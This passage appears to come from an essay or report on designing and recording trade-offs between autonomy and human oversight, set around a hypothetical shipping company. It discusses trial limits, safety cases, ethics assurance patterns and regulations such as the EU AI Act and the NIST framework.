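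Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably underrepresent the biases, fatigue, emotions and variety of real people, so they would use simulated users only for screening and early changes. This limit matters for supervisory work, because inattention is one of the main things a trial of supervisors has to detect. Kim's simulated pilot had the same weakness, because it always resumed interrupted tasks correctly.

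They reserve the third tier mainly for systems close to deployment. By then, however, the company may have built the control room and hired one operator for every four ships, and would be reluctant to accept that it needs one for every two. They also suggest using simple tasks with people for early assessments. A test with a few operators and a rough display could show within a day that a warning is incomprehensible, long before a full trial could show how many failures people miss.

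The machine-only benchmark still matters. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself, but the car also shares the road with human drivers and may hand control to the person inside.

### How far testbeds reach real work

Kargarnovin and colleagues sorted their 104 studies, published between 2015 and 2025, by the field they addressed. Because of rounding, the shares add up to 102%:

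| Field | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| General teamwork, with no particular industry | 22% |
| Games and entertainment | 19% |
| Aviation, military and defence | 12% |
| Emergency response and public safety | 11% |
| Healthcare | 9% |
| Transport and driving | 3% |
| Other fields | 26% |

The review describes a shift since 2020 towards applied settings with higher stakes. Its table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it classifies each study by the work it was about, and much of that work was simulated. The studies of dangerous work include a simulated intensive care unit, a simulated pandemic triage and a training scenario for drone operators. An experiment with volunteers flying a simulated drone and a study of working pilots would both count as aviation. The review also did not rate the quality of the studies, because their methods differed too much for a single scale.

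The setting can change how people react to similar problems. In one game, players and an AI often misunderstood each other, but the players stayed calm and thought both sides had made mistakes. In the simulated intensive care unit, adding an AI changed how the staff worked together and how well they performed. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that misunderstandings do less harm where people can easily recover from them. A designer can therefore use a game to learn whether players understand a message, but not whether a nurse on a night shift will question the AI while a patient is getting worse.

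They call for long-term studies of teams at work. These would help most with questions that short experiments can't answer, such as whether operators still read requests after a year.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Few failures occur during a trial of a reliable machine. If the software fails seriously once in 1,000 hours, fifty operators who each supervise it for 20 hours will see about one failure in total. To be 95% confident that operators miss fewer than 5% of failures, the company would have to watch them catch 59 out of 59, which would take about 59,000 hours.

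A trial can save time by simulating a failure every hour, but operators will then expect failures and look for them. Their performance would be a poor guide to how someone responds after months without a failure. Another option is to give each of 59 operators a single surprise failure late in a long trial. This is much more realistic, but the test is severe because it allows no misses. If operators missed 3% of failures on average, well within the limit, the chance that all 59 would catch theirs would be only about one in six. A larger trial could allow a few misses but would need more operators.

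Even a well-timed simulated failure differs from a real one. Operators know they are in a trial and that nobody will drown if they react badly. They may be more alert than usual because somebody is watching, or less careful because the ship isn't real. The trial also tests only the failures that somebody thought to list. If the engineers who designed the alarms write the list, it will probably contain the failures they designed alarms for. It is better to ask experienced operators or another team to write it, although they will miss some failures too.

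*Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from a series of US workshops chaired by Ufuk Topcu, points out that nobody should deploy an autonomous system widely without good evidence that it is safe, but some of that evidence can come only from wide deployment. The report also notes a lack of testbeds as complex as the places where people will use these systems. It recommends approving designs provisionally and continuing to check the assumptions behind them.

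For the shipping company, this could mean starting with two vessels per operator in quiet waters, with a second operator on call, and adding vessels only while the results stay within its limits. In a simulator, the company knows about every failure because it created them, but at sea, a mistake that the operator misses and that happens to do no harm may leave no trace. The company would therefore have to review a sample of recorded encounters, including ones where nobody noticed anything wrong.

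## Recording the choice so that others can question it

A shipping company that adds vessels only while its results stay within set limits may do so for years, and the engineers who set the limits may leave during that time. Their successors will need to know what the company chose, rejected and assumed, as will any operator, buyer or inspector who doubts the arrangement. Engineers could record this information in two kinds of document they already write: requirements, which specify what a system must do, and safety cases, which present the argument that it is safe enough to use.

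### From an interview to a requirement

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes how to write requirements for machines that work with people. Its general requirements come from published research and fall under ten themes, such as directability and calibrated trust (trusting a machine as much as it deserves). To adapt them to a particular system, designers interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, label their remarks by theme, and turn them into requirements.

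One of their examples is a planning tool for the army, which an interviewee said should indicate its confidence in its recommendations. The analysts filed this remark under calibrated trust, with others about relying on a machine too much or too little. They then rewrote it as a user story, a short statement of who wants what and why. In this one, a planner wants confidence levels for the tool's recommendations, with an explanation of the data and calculation behind them.

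A developer could not yet test this requirement. A testable version might require the tool to show, for each recommended route, the probability that a unit will arrive on time. It could also require that, in trials, units arrive on time on 85% to 95% of the routes the tool rates at 90%. This version is useful to a buyer because the tool can fail the test.

But neither version records a trade-off. The explanation takes time to read, so a planner in a hurry might do better with the number alone. This user story leaves out the reason that normally comes at the end, and even a complete story would include only the benefit to the planner.

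Interviews may also miss drawbacks, because people can usually say what they want from a machine more easily than what they would give up for it. McDermott and colleagues advise interviewers to reassure people that autonomy will not replace them. This probably helps people talk freely, but it could be untrue at a company that wants one operator to supervise four ships. There, it would also keep possible job losses, a major drawback for the operators, out of the discussion.

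The general requirements can also conflict, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge, because they are not all meant for the same system. In another example, an autonomous telescope closes its dome in high wind. One requirement lets the operator redirect the telescope if it starts to close the dome. The general list also requires a machine to keep itself safe when its information is wrong. If an astronomer wrongly believes that the wind is dropping and orders the dome to stay open, the telescope cannot meet both requirements.

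McDermott and colleagues also give conflicting advice on final authority. They tell designers to always keep automation subordinate to the operator, but also to consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. Each piece of advice could be right for a different function, but a finished requirement shows only which one the designers followed. McDermott and colleagues want designers to document their rationale and make it available to users, though they give no template for doing so.

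### Where a trade-off enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters. The regulator sets a goal, and the company argues that its system meets it. This leaves room for unusual designs, but it makes the regulator depend on the quality of the company's argument.

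*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to build such an argument for an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Notes beside the claim define its terms, and "adequately safe" means the company has reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers then divide the claim into one for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They keep dividing these claims until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result.

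For the shipping company, the main claim might be that one operator can safely supervise four vessels on a given route. A supporting claim would be that the operator catches the software's mistakes in time. This assumes that operators read requests before approving them, and that assumption belongs in a note beside the claim. Hawkins also links claims about the design to separate arguments about its operation, so the people running the control centre can see which safety claims depend on them.

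The company includes the risk it accepts in its definition of "adequately safe". For example, it might define the term as missing at most 5 failures per 100, and offer as evidence a simulation in which the design missed 3.

The rejected alternative has no obvious place in the main argument. In the same simulation, requiring approval for every action missed only 2 failures per 100, but the company decided against it. Hawkins wants the main argument to include only things with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard, and a design that nobody built has no such role. His rule has a good reason, since safety cases become unreadable when engineers add material just in case. But the definition of "adequately safe" can still justify including the alternative, because to show that reducing the risk further would be unreasonable, the company has to say which further reductions it considered.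 It would then have to write down that it accepted one more missed failure per 100 to save 30% of an operator's time.

Safety cases for the most capable AI models are newer, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about them nascent. Habli and colleagues point out that these safety cases mostly concern what a model can do, apart from any particular use. A safety case that leaves out the people who will use the model cannot record a trade-off about their workload or control.

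### Who gains and who bears the risk

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) adapts the safety case to cover trade-offs between safety and other aims. The pattern is a template whose main claim is that using a system is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines as nobody affected being able to reasonably reject the decision to use it.

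To support this claim, the designers list the groups affected and fill in three tables. These show how each group benefits, what risks remain for it, and how the system limits its members' autonomy, including their ability to stop the machine. The designers then consider the three tables together:

1. They remove unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit.
2. They check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.
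3. They and the affected groups, or people those groups trust, discuss what remains and adjust it until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

Porter and colleagues apply the template to an imaginary robo-taxi service. Taxis might hit pedestrians, so if pedestrians gained little from the service, those responsible for it would have to offer them more benefits or compensate them. Human taxi drivers might need retraining. Residents might agree to the service if the council published air quality data and reconsidered the service if air quality fell below an agreed threshold. This last condition is particularly useful because it specifies in advance what would reopen the decision.

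The shipping company would find the same tables uncomfortable, because they show that it saves wages while its remaining operators have more to supervise and fishing crews bear some of the collision risk, perhaps for no benefit.

Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of the pattern's entries, such as psychological harm or limits on autonomy. They also worry that powerful groups could dominate the discussion, so they recommend including an independent person such as an ethicist. They do not explain what should happen if the groups never agree. The pattern also covers one proposed system at a time, so people can ask for changes to that system but may never hear about designs the company rejected before consulting them.

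*Ethics in conversation* (2023) uses the pattern for an autonomous AI voice agent in healthcare. Habli and colleagues include it in a larger argument, alongside claims about the safety of the whole system and of the AI model inside it, so that people can trace how the claims are connected. For example, a hospital may claim that its AI system will not recommend an unnecessary drug to a patient with sepsis. That claim depends on how heavily the developers penalised such recommendations in training. If the ship's veto period were linked in a similar way, an engineer who wanted to shorten it would see that a claim about human control depended on its length.

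### What a usable record contains

Requirements, safety cases and the ethics pattern each cover part of what someone would need to dispute a design. Combining them suggests a record with six entries, which the company with four vessels per operator could fill in like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Alternatives | The company chose approval of critical actions only. It rejected approval of every action because it would keep operators too busy, full delegation because it missed too many failures, and a timed veto because the chosen design was better on every measure. |
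| Measures and their uncertainty | Operators are occupied 55% of the time, respond in 15 seconds and miss 3 failures per 100. The likely range for missed failures is 2 to 4.3, from 1,000 simulated failures. No real operator has tried the design. |
| Who gains and who bears the cost | The company pays fewer operators. Each operator has more to supervise. Crews of nearby boats bear the risk of missed failures, and nobody consulted them. |
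| Limits that were not traded | Operators may be occupied at most 70% of the time and miss at most 5 failures per 100. |
| Who decided | The head of operations decided. Two operators objected that the simulation left out fog. |
| What would reopen the decision | Either limit is exceeded, operators typically approve requests in under two seconds, the software changes, or the company wants to add a fifth vessel. |

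The entry on uncertainty helps readers judge how far to trust the figures. Without it, "3 per 100" looks like a fact about operators, when it is only a model's estimate. Naming the decision-maker lets readers check whether that person had the authority to accept the risk. If the record includes an objection about fog and the first serious failure happens in fog, the company will know that it was warned and can ask why nobody acted on the warning.

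The conditions for reopening the decision are probably the easiest entry to write badly. "If safety declines" is no use because nobody can tell when it has happened. A computer can record every day whether approval times fall below two seconds, though someone still has to look at the results. *Assured Autonomy* argues that an assurance holds only in its intended context, so the assurance should specify what it does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes. For the ships, this could mean recording that the figures apply to one route in summer. If the company then moved the ships to a busier route, anyone could point out that the old figures no longer supported the design.

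The record should fit on a page or two, with detailed results kept elsewhere. An operator is unlikely to search a 300-page safety case to find out why there is no button for taking over the steering.

### What official texts ask for

Official texts on AI and autonomy more often ask for a level of human oversight than for an account of what the designers gave up to provide it. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, comes closest to asking for such an account, though only in general terms. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and explainability, warns that they can conflict, and asks organisations to resolve the conflicts openly and with good reasons. However, the framework is voluntary and sets no method for doing this. Human control is not one of the seven characteristics, so a company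 could discuss all of them without mentioning the trade-off between autonomy and control.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. A provider could meet these requirements without naming any alternative to the design it chose.

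Annex IV of the Act goes further. It requires a provider's technical documentation to include the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14. This documentation comes close to a compulsory trade-off record, but providers write it for the authorities, so operators may never see it. The duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

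In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance that covers teams of people and AI. It distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI system works towards the person's goal, from collaboration, in which the two share goals and can work out a solution together. Applicants have to classify their system and justify the classification. This obliges them to be clear about who has authority, but they can justify their classification without comparing it with another one.

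A Department of Defense directive, revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. They could ask for a record of design trade-offs at either review, as the Defense Science Board urged in 2012, but the directive does not require them to.

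If a regulator requires only a minimum level of oversight, a company can comply by adding a veto button that nobody has time to use. Requiring companies to state their trade-offs is not enough on its own either, because a company can honestly record that it gave up nearly all human control to save money. A regulator who wants to prevent both failures has to set a minimum and also ask for the reasons behind the design.

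### When the record becomes paperwork

The best-known warning about such documents comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Hawkins quotes his verdict that it was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, so his review supports both the critics of safety cases and those who want to improve them.

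Nancy Leveson objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and that they often write the safety case after the design is finished, too late to change it. Both problems could easily affect trade-off records too. A team that has already made its choice can invent two weak alternatives, give them poor scores and present the result as a comparison.

Hawkins believes that better practice would help more than new notation. In his method, engineers stop after each layer of the argument to look for ways it could be wrong, and deal with these before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case, and the company updates it when the system or its use changes. This is sensible, and it would make it harder to pass off weak alternatives as real ones. But the argument for trade-off records is no stronger than the argument for safety cases. Habli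 and colleagues, who include Hawkins, concede that industries adopt safety cases because they seem reasonable, without conclusive evidence that they work.

A company can at least check whether its own records affect its decisions. If it has written twenty and none has changed a design or reopened a decision, they are probably just a formality. It can also check when each record was written, since one written after the control room was built cannot have influenced the choice.

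### Whether records shift blame to operators

A record can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Suppose it includes the assumption that operators read every request. After a collision, the company could cite this line and say the operator failed to do their job, even if requests were arriving faster than anyone could read them. Porter and colleagues mention the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for events they could barely control. They suggest that a robo-taxi in trouble should perhaps stop safely before handing control to anyone, so that its passengers do not take the blame in this way.

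The record should state assumptions about people as predictions and name a manager responsible for checking them. For example, it might say "We expect operators to read at least 95% of requests, and will check this every month." If that turns out to be wrong, the company has to change something. "Operators shall read every request" is instead a duty, which puts the operator at fault if it turns out to be impossible.

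Fear of blame can also keep the record from working, because if operators hide near misses, the person who could reopen a decision will not learn of the observations that should prompt them to do so. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (Chirgwin, 2026) describes an invented control centre for driverless mining trucks where operators are unsure when to step in and report few near misses because they expect criticism. Chirgwin's remedies include showing operators what they are authorised to do in each situation and promising not to blame them for interventions made in good faith. The scenario is not evidence that these remedies work, but the problem is plausible. Habli and colleagues also warn that people cannot oversee an AI system well if they do not feel safe disagreeing with it.

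Companies have reasons to fear the record too. A lawyer for the crew of a sunken fishing boat could use a sentence saying that the company accepted one more missed failure per 100 to save operator time. The company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write something vague, or nothing. But the same sentence would help an operator accused of negligence, because it shows that the company expected some failures to get through. If records are voluntary, companies are likely to be least frank about the choices that outsiders most need to question, which is a good argument for making some entries compulsory.
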